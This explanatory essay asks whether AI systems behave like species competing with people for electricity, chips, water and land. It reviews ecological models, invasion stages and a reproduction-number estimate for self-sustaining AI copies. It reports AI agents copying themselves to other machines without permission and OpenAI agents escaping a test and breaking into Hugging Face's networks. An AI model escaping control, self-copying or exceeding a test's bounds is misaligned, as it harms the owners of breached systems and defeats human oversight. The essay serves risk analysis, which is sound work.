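# Are AI Systems Like Species Competing for Resources?

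## What is being compared, and what the ecological terms mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe AI systems in terms borrowed from ecology and evolution: as an invasive species, a rival for the place humans occupy on Earth, or a lineage evolving by natural selection. Such comparisons date back to 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. They appeared in headlines in 2026, when AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. Some researchers use the comparisons to argue that AI could escape human control or take resources people need. Others think the comparisons are misleading, because people design AI systems, own them and decide where they run.

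### Three comparisons and two kinds of claim

In the invasive-species comparison, software escapes from where its makers keep it, finds machines to run on, multiplies and does damage before anyone can remove it. In the comparison with a rival for the human niche, AI systems come to use the electricity, land or money that people live on, and people end up with less. This can start while people still control the systems. In the lineage comparison, AI systems that are more likely to be copied become more common, and after many rounds of copying the systems in use may have traits that nobody chose.

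Invasion and rivalry are both versions of an ecological claim, that one population displaces another by using what the other needs. The lineage comparison is an evolutionary claim, that selection among AI variants changes what AI systems are like. Either claim can be true without the other. If 100 identical copies of a program double every week, there are 102,400 after ten weeks, and the machines they run on may well be in short supply, but the program hasn't changed. Suppose instead that there are 90 copies of version A, which just replace themselves each week, and 10 of version B, which leave one and a half copies each. After ten weeks, B outnumbers A by about 577 to 90. If the owner of the machines had held the total at 100 throughout by deleting copies at random, B would still have about 86 of the places, so the typical copy would have changed from A to B without anyone outside losing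 anything.

Whether B is nastier than A depends on why B left more copies. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection does not by itself make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Boudry also distinguishes the evolutionary claim from instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. That argument applies to any sufficiently capable planner, even without selection or copying.

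*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) presents an ecological model of population growth without evolution. In its simplest form, each of *N* active AI systems tries to add more systems. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ systems on average. Over the same interval, a fraction μ of the existing systems disappears. The expected change is *N*(κ*q* − μ), so the population grows when κ*q* is larger than μ and shrinks when it is smaller. The model holds the mix of systems fixed as their number changes, so the population can grow explosively but cannot evolve.

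People routinely use evidence for one claim to support the other. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes two arguments. The first, which is evolutionary, is that imperfect attempts to control reproduction favour whichever variants escape the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The second is that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert some that people cannot live without. The second argument does not depend on evolution, because it applies equally to a self-copying system that never changes.

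The three scientists make this distinction when challenged. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, some by breaking into the host machine, and adds that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Self-copying directly supports the ecological claim but is only a precondition for the evolutionary one.

### The words from ecology

A population is a group of organisms of one species living in one area. A resource is something they use up or occupy, such as food, water, light, or nesting holes, so that less remains for others. A condition, such as temperature, affects organisms but is not consumed by them. A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs to maintain itself.

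Competition requires a shared resource and a shortage. Foxes and owls do not compete for oxygen, though both need it, because there is plenty. They do compete for voles in a winter when there are few. The same is true inside a computer. In *Evolving AI* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2026), the neurologist Steven Novella describes research programs such as Avida and Tierra, in which pieces of code mutate, reproduce and compete, sometimes for the computer's own resources. *Serious Games* (2026) proposes studying humans and AI with the war of attrition, a model that biologists built for animal contests. In this model, each side holds out for a time that depends on how much it values the prize. The model requires both sides to want the prize for themselves, which is a large assumption to make about software.

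An introduced species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, somewhere it did not live before. Conservation X Labs' *How conservationists are combating invasive species* (2025) lists boat hulls, forgotten shipping crates and soil in tyre treads among the accidental routes. Many introduced species stay where people put them. Wheat, for example, grows across North America because farmers sow it every year. An introduced species counts as invasive only if it also establishes itself, spreads and does harm, as the brown rat has on islands around the world. Part of the harm occurs because ecosystems that evolved in isolation are not adapted to the new competitors, predators and diseases.

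AI systems are already "introduced" in this sense nearly everywhere, because people put them there, but comparing them to invasive species is a much stronger claim.

### The words from computing

A model is a trained neural network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Weights are stored in files, and anyone with access can copy them without taking anything from the original, so they are not a resource in the ecologist's sense. Compute, the processing hardware and running time that an AI system needs, is a resource in that sense because capacity used by one system is not available to another at the same moment.

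A copy of the weights on a disk does nothing, like a seed in a jar. Once it is running on hardware, it is an AI instance. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, for example by running commands, browsing the web or starting other agents.

To measure a population, Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, which they call units, rather than machines, processes or calls to a service. Copying weights or moving a system to another machine adds a unit only if it results in another active system that can help add more. A controlling agent and fifty subagents that act as one system are one unit, though they may be fifty-one instances. Recruiting an AI system that was already running also adds a unit, so a new unit need not be a descendant of an existing one. This last rule suits a theory of growth but not a theory of evolution, where offspring have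 to inherit something from a parent.

The word "species" has no good equivalent for AI systems. Biologists usually define an animal species by which individuals can breed with one another, and models do not breed. "Population" applies much better, and it is enough for most of the serious arguments.

As of December 2026, AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, break into real computer systems and work together in very large numbers. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to Crawley and Tanaka. Müller and colleagues note that agents have also copied themselves to other machines without permission in experiments.

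### From Butler to the headlines

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published the best-known early version of this comparison in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863. A later article with the same heading, archived in Papers Past, calls the letter Butler's most notable contribution to the newspaper and traces its ideas into his novel *Erewhon*.

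Butler described machines as a new kingdom alongside plants and animals, with the lever as their common ancestor and the watch as a small descendant of bulky thirteenth-century clocks. In his account, machines evolved through people selecting the useful ones, much as living things evolved through natural selection.

Butler then asks what creature will succeed humans as master of the Earth, and answers that it will be the machine, with people in the position that horses and dogs now hold. He conjectured that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them, as people depend on livestock. That dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and the letter is inconsistent about whether they ever will. One passage says that the making of new machines will remain in human hands for ever, while another grants that machines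 may acquire reproductive organs after all, since people would like nothing better. Even while the dependence lasts, it protects people as a group more than any individual. Butler's remark that meat-eating has greatly added to the happiness of animals seems ironic, and the letter closes by demanding the destruction of every machine. In Butler's story, people lose their place through growing reliance on machines, and scarcity plays no part.

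Recent versions of the comparison differ a good deal in what they claim. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich, opens with an evolutionary claim from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that natural selection will favour AI systems that put their own survival first if people program them wrongly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of "a new artificial species of superintelligences" in a September 2026 post, which CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He was describing what would follow if the companies did succeed in controlling their systems. The species would then obey a tiny handful of people, and those people were what he feared.

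The science writer Matt Ridley finds ecology reassuring. In a speech reported by the Rational Optimist Society, he predicted "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI" that would keep each other in check, as rivals and enemies keep any one predator from taking over. Such a balance would help prevent a single AI from dominating, but it would protect bystanders less, since ten AI populations that hold each other in balance can together use as much electricity as one.

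The press attached the phrase "invasive species" to the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry within weeks. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* puts the words in quotation marks, as if quoting an expert, but the article quotes all three scientists and none of them uses the phrase. Edwards (2026), in *Scientists warn AI could become capable of Darwinian evolution*, states that researchers made the comparison but quotes nobody making it. The institute's announcement mentions resistant bacteria, pests and the rabies virus, and the scientists' July reply to Boudry compares AI to a virus crossing from animals to humans. Neither contains the phrase. A headline writer probably supplied it, and it fits badly because bacterial resistance illustrates evolution under attempted control, whereas an invasive species can do damage without evolving.

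Perrigo's TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (1 September 2026) uses the comparison in its proper ecological sense. Perrigo wrote it after OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In ecological terms, the agents escaped but did not become established, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's own hardware (Foundation for American Innovation, *On the Loose*, 2026). Experts also dispute the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American that the system had not really run amok, and the magazine describes an agent that pursued a cybersecurity test far beyond what the researchers intended.

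### The case against the picture of a species

Many biologists dislike this sort of writing. PZ Myers, in Pharyngula's *Biology don't care* (2026), complained on 14 September that AI advocates talking among themselves online use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". Examples are easy to find. TechRadar's article claims that evolution has defeated every human attempt to stop bacteria and pests, but people have eradicated at least one infectious disease, smallpox. The same article suggests that once one AI system finds a way to escape control, every other system could learn it immediately. The systems would then not differ in that respect, so selection would have nothing to act on. But careless use of these concepts by enthusiasts does not show that careful use must fail. Two of the three scientists behind the 2026 warning are evolutionary biologists, and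 the ecological claim does not rely on evolutionary theory.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) challenges a deeper assumption, that advanced AI will behave much as organisms do. Animals with brains got their drives from natural selection, and those drives serve reproduction. Engineers built AI systems, which have no such history, so there is no reason to attribute animal motives to them. This is a strong objection to inferring a will to survive from the word "species", but a weak one to the growth model above, in which a unit can spread without wanting anything, as knotweed does.

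The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It groups AI with electricity and the internet, and objects that utopian and dystopian forecasts alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species". It criticizes the familiar chart that ranks mice, apes, humans and future AI by intelligence, arguing that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans owe this power to technology, since people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the climate. On this view, AI adds to human power, so it should be compared with people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense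 in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

They also explain the spread of AI differently. In their account, AI spreads because people and firms adopt it, whereas rats spread without anyone's approval. The pace depends on how quickly organisations can change their habits, which took decades for earlier general-purpose technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes and copies itself. They class this as a misalignment risk, to be met mainly by better securing the systems it might attack. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They are reassured partly because a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that argument somewhat, since it began inside a test, before any such trust. Their criticism of intelligence rankings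 does not affect the ecological claim, which doesn't depend on a ranking. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals with no intelligence. Their strongest point against the ecological claim concerns ownership. A data centre that takes a town's electricity does so, at present, for a company with customers, so it is not obvious that the AI system is the competitor.

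## Deciding who competes, and for what

When a data centre and a town draw on the same power lines, the town's competitor could be the running copies of a model, the family of models they belong to, or the company that pays the bill. Researchers must choose one before writing any equations, because the same event can be a loss, a gain or no change depending on which they choose.

### Instances, lineages and firms

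In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) define an AI instance as the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference model. One copy of a bigger model counts as several instances. If a company runs 100 copies of a small model and 20 copies of a model that needs eight times as much compute, the small model has more copies, but the large one accounts for 160 of the company's 260 instances. Counting this way makes sense for studying who uses up a resource.

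In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited policy, for example because they come from the same model family or training recipe. The revenue that instances earn can pay for more instances in the next cycle of training and deployment. At present, though, a firm signs the contract for those extra instances, and it may run several lineages at once.

Suppose a company rents 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models) and uses them for models from two developers, Alder and Birch. Whether each of the company's decisions counts as competition depends on what we treat as a competitor.

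| The company's decision | Instances | Lineages | Firms that use compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 100 instances of an old Alder model with a new Alder model | The old model loses 100 places | No change | No change |
| Move 100 GPUs from Alder's models to Birch's | 100 Alder instances stop and 100 Birch instances start | Birch gains at Alder's expense | No change |
| Outbid a hospital for 100 more GPUs and split them equally | 100 more AI instances run | Both grow | The company gains at the hospital's expense |

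Only the purchase of extra GPUs takes compute from anyone else, and in that case both lineages grow while a hospital loses out. The move from Alder to Birch is purely competition between lineages and would have no noticeable effect on patients. Fierce competition among AI models is therefore weak evidence that they compete with people.

Instances are also less independent than animals. Copies in one lineage share weights and often hardware, so one fault can stop them all. Lo and Zhao build their model around such shared failures. Ten thousand voles have roughly ten thousand separate chances of surviving a winter, but ten thousand copies of one model may all be lost together if the developer discovers a flaw and withdraws the model.

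For the town beside the data centre, the company is the natural unit to treat as a competitor today. It signs the power contract, a regulator can fine it, and it can change its software and still use just as much electricity. A lineage of AI systems would become the better unit if it could keep its compute after its owner stopped paying.

### Two services on one cluster

The standard equations for competition, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed in the 1920s, apply to anything that multiplies until crowding stops it. For example, two agent services might share a computing cluster, one writing code and the other translating documents. As the cluster fills, queues lengthen and compute costs more. If each service had the cluster to itself, the coding service would be worth expanding to 1,000 instances and the translation service to 800.

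Let *x*₁ be the number of coding instances and *x*₂ the number of translation instances. In the notation of Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion*, their rates of change are:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*x*₁ [1 − (*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂)/*K*₁]

d*x*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*x*₂ [1 − (*x*₂ + *a*₂₁*x*₁)/*K*₂]

Each *r* is the rate at which a service grows when the cluster is nearly empty. Each *K* is a carrying capacity, the number of instances at which a service stops growing when it runs alone, so *K*₁ is 1,000 and *K*₂ is 800. The competition coefficient *a*₁₂ measures how much one translation instance slows the coding service's growth, compared with one more coding instance, and *a*₂₁ measures the effect of a coding instance on the translation service. A coefficient of 0 means the other service has no effect, so the two occupy separate niches. A coefficient of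 1 means an instance of the other service slows growth as much as one of the service's own, so the two share a niche.

Adding a single instance of one service to a cluster where the other is at its ceiling shows which service wins. With 1,000 coding instances running, the translation service grows at a rate of *r*₂(1 − *a*₂₁*K*₁/*K*₂). If the coefficient is 1, the term in brackets is 1 − 1,000/800, or −0.25, and the translation service dies out. For a single coding instance on a cluster with 800 translation instances, the term is 1 − 800/1,000, or +0.2, and the coding service multiplies. The coding service therefore excludes the translation service.

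Suppose both coefficients are 0.5, perhaps because the services are busy at different hours. Both brackets are then positive: 0.375 for the translation service and 0.6 for the coding service. Each can grow from a single instance while the other is at its ceiling, so both persist. The coding service settles at (*K*₁ − *a*₁₂*K*₂)/(1 − *a*₁₂*a*₂₁) = 600/0.75 = 800, and the translation service at 300/0.75 = 400. In general, the two coexist when *K*₁ > *a*₁₂*K*₂ and *K*₂ > *a*₂₁*K*₁, which *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) writes as 1/*a*₂₁ > *K*₁/*K*₂ > *a*₁₂.

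A population that coexists with a competitor may still be smaller than it would be alone. The translation service survives with half the instances it would have had, so the population sizes matter as well as whether the two can coexist. The condition for coexistence depends on how much crowding each service can bear, and does not include the growth rates *r*₁ and *r*₂. Those rates determine how quickly the cluster fills, but a service does not win just because it copies itself twice as fast.

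The coefficients can also exceed 1, if each service harms the other more than it harms itself. With both at 1.5, neither can enter when the other is at its ceiling, so whichever fills the cluster first keeps it. If both coefficients are 1 and the two ceilings are equal, neither service has an advantage. *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection* (2007) notes that theorists have paid this case little attention. Badali and Zilman show that the two populations then fluctuate at random until one reaches zero, and that the average time this takes grows only as a power of the population size. If their niches differ at all, that time includes a part that grows exponentially with population size, so large populations can coexist for a very long time. A difference in niche also helps newcomers. In Badali and Zilman's model, the chance that a single immigrant succeeds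 falls linearly as niche overlap rises.

A numerous competitor can eliminate a population even if its coefficient is small. Suppose each instance of an AI service takes only a hundredth of a place from a human population, but the service can grow to 100,000 instances. Together they take 1,000 places, so a population with a ceiling of 800 dies out. A forecast therefore needs both the harm per instance and the number of instances at which growth stops.

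### From scarce nutrients to prices

The Lotka–Volterra equations contain no explicit resource. The ecologist David Tilman's 1980 rule includes one. When several species compete for a single resource, the winner is the species that can maintain its population at the lowest level of that resource. Ecologists call that level *R*\*.

Suppose two algae need phosphorus, and each loses a tenth of its cells every day. One has a daily growth rate of 0.5 times the phosphorus concentration, and the other 0.4 times. The faster grower's gains match its losses at a concentration of 0.20 (0.1 divided by 0.5), and the slower one's at 0.25. Above 0.25 both increase, and their growth lowers the phosphorus concentration. Between 0.25 and 0.20 the faster grower increases while the slower one declines. The concentration stops falling at 0.20, which is too low for the slower alga to survive.

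In a market, scarcity raises the price of a resource, so the competitor that can survive on the least resource corresponds to the one that can survive at the highest price. Suppose that, after its other costs, the coding service earns $3.00 for each GPU-hour and the translation service earns $2.40. At a rental price of $2.00, both owners add instances, and their demand pushes the price up. Above $2.40, the translation service loses money on each GPU-hour, and its owner starts to switch instances off. The owner of the coding service can keep bidding up to $3.00. Tilman's rule can reasonably be restated in terms of prices because the theory behind it was adapted from microeconomics, as Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) point out in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*.

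The simple version assumes that each coding instance earns as much as the last, but customers run out. If coding jobs beyond the first 600 GPUs earn only $2.00 an hour, the translation service gets the remaining machines. Tilman's theory covers this case too. Two species can live together when they compete for several resources and each runs short of a different one. Here the coding service runs short of customers before it runs short of compute.

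Owners cause a deeper problem for the analogy with algae. An owner who wants market share can subsidise the translation service by $0.70 per GPU-hour, raising its bid to $3.10. On 1,000 GPUs running all year, the subsidy costs about $6.1 million, which a large company might consider cheap. Algae have no investors, but outside capital matters a great deal in this industry. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that investment in data centres has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets. An owner can also withdraw a service even when it is most successful, because of a court order or because a replacement is ready. And high compute prices lead people to build more capacity, whereas algae cannot increase their supply of phosphorus.

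Tilman's rule should therefore work best over months, while capacity is fixed, and for services that have to fund themselves from their earnings. Over years, or when a service has a rich backer, ranking services by earnings can easily give the wrong winner.

### How far competitive exclusion can be trusted

In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, on a steady supply of food, and one drove the other extinct. Ecologists named the principle of competitive exclusion after him. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, objected that Gause had never stated it clearly and that the naturalist Joseph Grinnell had, in 1904. Hardin stated it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It applies to two populations that do not interbreed, do the same thing in the same place, and multiply at rates that differ even slightly.

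Hardin illustrated the competitive exclusion principle with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their joint savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. Eventually the depositor with the higher rate has everything. But if the two start equal and the bank pays interest once a year, that depositor needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 percent of the money. The principle doesn't specify how long exclusion takes, and for two nearly equal AI services, the prices, the hardware and the services themselves will all have changed long before it happens.

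Hardin also held that no observation could refute the principle. If two similar species persist together, a defender of the principle concludes that they must differ in some way and looks for the difference. Hardin admitted the risk of circularity but replied that scientists test whole systems of ideas, never single laws. He cited experiments by Thomas Park and colleagues, who spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one.

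The best-known difficulty comes from *The Paradox of the Plankton*, in which Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species of drifting algae can live together in a fairly uniform environment when they all need much the same materials. Those materials are very scarce in summer, so competition should be severe and leave only one species. Hutchinson observed that the proof of exclusion assumes a system at equilibrium, which natural waters may never reach. Later theory supports this suspicion. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) explains that coexistence becomes possible if conditions vary so that each competitor has periods in which it does better. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can live on just four resources, and showed that earlier proofs to the contrary had relied on a very restrictive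 assumption about growth rates. According to *Modeling cooperation and competition in biological communities* (2021), the ecologist Palmer listed 120 processes that let competitors coexist.

Simha and colleagues accept that competitive exclusion is logically true but dispute its usefulness as a starting point. In a sample of recent coexistence studies, researchers judged that, on average, only 41 percent of the species pairs they tested could coexist stably, and the most common figure was zero. Yet natural communities usually contain many species. Simha and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the method's assumptions that resources are scarce, the environment is static, and one species always gains at another's expense.

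The market for compute changes faster than most, with new models every few months and prices that shift in response. Exclusion between AI services should often stall for the same reasons it stalls in plankton. Firms can also stop exclusion deliberately. The methods Hardin listed include forming a cartel, lobbying for laws that restrain rivals, and selling a slightly different product protected by a patent. Governments that fear an eventual monopoly also pass laws to preserve competition.

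Cooperation between native species is another obstacle to a takeover. Bray, Fan and Wang (2018), in *Phase Transitions in Mutualistic Communities under Invasion*, modelled an invader entering a community of two native species, which each need a shared energy source and a substance that only the other produces. Physics World's *Can native superorganisms keep invasive species at bay?* reports that the invader could fail even when it was fitter than either native alone, because it had to beat the pair as a unit. In other runs it took over and both natives died out. Bray, Fan and Wang, in *Invasion-Induced Phase Transitions in Microbial Ecosystems*, report that as a complete competitor's fitness rises, the community switches abruptly from natives to invader, and the two never coexist. A parasite that feeds on the natives' products can live alongside them.

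If people are the cooperating natives, a population of AI systems would have to match power engineers, chip makers, miners and farmers together to take over the whole human niche, not just be better than any one of them. But AI systems also have many human partners, and partners can help an invader. In *Invasion waves in the presence of a mutualist* (2017), a third species that benefits one competitor shifts the outcome in that competitor's favour, whether it is the resident or the newcomer, and an invader with such a partner spreads faster. The abrupt switch in Bray and colleagues' model is also a reason not to take much comfort from a long run of failed invasions.

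### How much do AI and people overlap?

Electricity is the easiest shared resource to measure. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of it. The agency expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world total. These figures include data centres that mostly store files or run websites, so AI's share is smaller. Electricity use by AI-focused centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

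Even the growth is modest on a world scale. Data centres added roughly 70 TWh of demand in 2025, about 8 percent of the global increase. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) names industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main drivers. In the United States, however, data centres drove half of the growth in power demand, according to IEA figures reported in *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025* (Paraskova, 2026). Within a country the load is concentrated in a few places, and by 2027 a single server rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Because competition for electricity happens on a grid, a world average is a poor guide to how much competition a town faces.

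A larger load does not always leave its neighbours worse off. The IEA finds that new demand can force investment and raise prices where supply is tight, but that a steady new customer can lower prices where a system has spare capacity, by spreading the fixed costs. The effect also depends on how regulators divide the cost of new lines. In Lotka–Volterra terms, the competition coefficient between a data centre and a household can be high on one grid and negative on another.

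Some developers in the United States avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site, which could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. This shifts the competition to gas turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and other buyers now wait behind these developers.

Greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. The energy an AI system uses for a given task has been falling at least tenfold each year, and the IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But agents, reasoning models and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

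The shortage of memory chips is sharper. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking chips of the same basic type that phones and laptops use. A factory that makes more of one has less capacity for the other, so here AI does compete with people for the same resource. The IEA says that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed within about six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. But the harm to people is more expensive laptops, which doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

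The heat data centres produce puts a rough upper limit on the water they can evaporate for cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, and evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours. If every data centre in the world had got rid of all its heat by evaporation in 2025, together they would have evaporated some 700 billion litres. People withdraw around 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, nearly 6,000 times as much. The estimate leaves out the water that power stations and chip factories use. As with electricity, the local share matters, because plentiful water on one continent doesn't relieve a drought on another.

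Data-centre buildings occupy very little land, but solar panels to power them could occupy much more. A good site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If panels convert a fifth of that and cover a third of the ground, leaving the rest for spacing and access, supplying all 950 TWh in 2030 would take about 8,000 square kilometres. That is three times the area of Luxembourg, or less than 0.01% of the world's ice-free land.

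### Does competition for land end by itself?

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi argues that humans and AI will come into conflict over land, but only for a time. He expects AI systems to run on solar power, the most abundant energy source, and their panels could take land that people need for crops, leaving people "paneled out". But panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in wet tropical forests, under persistent cloud and at high latitudes. Bardi compares this limit to the treeline on a mountain, above which grass survives because the trees that would shade it out cannot live there. He expects AI systems eventually to move most of their energy supply into space, where sunlight is about seven times as strong as at the best sites on the ground, while people keep the temperate and polar regions.

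Bardi says that Gause's law of competitive exclusion requires replicators that vary and persist to different degrees. That is a requirement for natural selection, not for exclusion, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument about land.

Scale is the more serious problem for the first half of the story. On the assumptions used above, covering 1 percent of ice-free land with solar panels would produce about 150,000 TWh a year, more than five times the world's present electricity consumption. AI is nowhere near needing that much. If the 950 TWh projected for 2030 then tripled every five years, it would reach that level in a little over two decades, but growth that fast would first have to overcome the shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections that already slow it down.

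If demand did grow so large, the treeline would be a weak defence, because panels under cloud still produce some power, as Bardi concedes, whereas trees die above the treeline. Farmland would be a refuge only if farming earned more there than solar power, and on price alone it doesn't. A hectare of panels at a good site might produce 1,170 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $35,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour, while a hectare of wheat brings in about $1,000. With half the sunshine, the panels would still earn about $17,500. Panels cost far more to install than wheat does to sow, which narrows the gap but doesn't obviously close it. Fields are protected today because buyers of solar power need so little land, deserts are cheap, and governments decide what people may build on farmland.

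The move into space has a similar weakness. Bardi expects AI systems to leave the Earth's surface for space because the sunlight is better there. But a growing population usually fills the best habitat and then spreads to the second best. Panels in orbit would reduce the demand for fields only if launching them, shielding them and shedding their waste heat cost less than covering another field with panels. Bardi discusses the heat and radiation as engineering problems but gives no costs for any of it.

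Even if Bardi is right about how the competition ends, it can do permanent harm while it lasts. A population that shrinks by 10 percent a year has lost 96 percent of its members after 30 years, and it gains nothing if its competitor leaves the year after. His argument therefore requires the migration to happen faster than the displacement, but the essay doesn't estimate the speed of either.

The need for minerals contradicts the claim that the competition is only temporary. Bardi expects AI systems to mine whatever people have left in the ground, since chips and panels need copper, gallium, silver and much else. People would live by recycling the ruins of the previous civilisation, with simpler technology and in smaller numbers. He calls this peaceful coexistence in separate niches. In the competition equations, it resembles the translation service at 400 instances, where both populations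 survive but one stays well below the size it could have had alone.

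## Estimating whether software could spread without its owners

On the shared cluster, the coding and translation services grew because their owners paid for more instances. An invasive population keeps growing after people stop helping it, and often while people are trying to remove it. To do the same, AI systems would have to find hardware, pay for it or take it, and copy themselves faster than people deleted the copies.

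### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists usually divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. *The spread of non-native species*, a review, credits this scheme to Blackburn and colleagues. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* lists the series of barriers a species must pass along the way: geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and environment. The scheme also covers invasions that fail and populations that boom and then collapse.

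| Stage | For a plant or animal | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry it past a barrier such as an ocean | The weights leave the machines where the developer keeps them |
| Introduction | It lives outside captivity or cultivation | An instance runs without an owner or customer directing it |
| Establishment | The population sustains itself | Copies replace themselves at least as fast as people remove them |
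| Spread | The population expands into new areas | Copies persist on new networks and with new hosting companies |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so transport is already complete for these models. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights private. In the Hugging Face break-in, even transport was incomplete, because the weights never left OpenAI. Transport is also incomplete when a copied agent program still sends its requests to the developer's servers, because the developer can stop every copy at once. A model that a company runs on rented servers is still in cultivation, like wheat, no matter how many instances the company runs.

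Establishment requires much more than escape. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* defines an established population as one that has grown large enough to sustain itself, and a single stray software instance falls far short of that. Spread is harder to define because biologists have no widely accepted threshold for it.

### What a copy has to earn

Whether a population establishes itself depends on its reproduction number, the average number of successful copies that one copy produces before someone removes it. The population grows if this number is above one and eventually dies out if it is below one.

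Suppose a copy of an AI system earns $60 a day and pays $50 a day for hardware. It saves $10 a day, and another copy costs $100 to start, so it can afford one every ten days. If it has a 2 percent chance of removal each day, it lasts 50 days on average, saves $500 and leaves about five copies. If the daily chance is 20 percent, it lasts five days, saves $50 and leaves half a copy. In general:

reproduction number = (daily surplus ÷ cost of a new copy) ÷ daily chance of removal

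In the first case the population grows by about 8 percent a day and doubles every nine days. In the second it shrinks by about 10 percent a day, so 1,000 copies become 350 in ten days. The population stays level if 10 percent of copies are removed each day. Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition makes the same comparison, with κ*q* equal to 0.1 new copies a day and μ equal to 0.02 or 0.2.

The figure of half a copy assumes that a copy's savings remain available after it is gone, for example because the copies share an account. If each copy has to save the whole $100 itself, only 11 percent of those facing the higher risk last the ten days, and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.12. At the lower risk, the average falls only from 5 to about 4.5.

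Luck also matters while there are few copies. If copying and removal happen at random times, a line started by a single copy with a reproduction number of five still has a one-in-five chance of dying out. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the chance is ten in eleven.

The price of hardware is the only one of the four inputs that anyone can look up. At the rental price of $2.00 per GPU-hour used earlier, $50 a day pays for about one GPU. The cost of starting a copy is a rough estimate. The earnings and the removal rate are guesses, and the reproduction number is very sensitive to both. At a 2 percent removal rate, it is five if a copy earns $60 a day, two if it earns $54, and one half if it earns $51.

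Earnings would probably fall as the population grew, because the copies would compete for the same customers. Suppose every 1,000 copies lower each copy's earnings by $1 a day. At a 2 percent removal rate, a copy needs a surplus of only $2 a day to replace itself, so growth stops when earnings fall to $52, at 8,000 copies. According to *Multiple source locations and long-distance dispersal explain the rapid spread*, a study of an amphibian invasion, introduced species often follow this kind of S-shaped curve, with a slow start while numbers are small. For software, the ceiling could be lower than 8,000, because a growing population would also push up hardware prices and attract more attention.

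### What the copying tests measured

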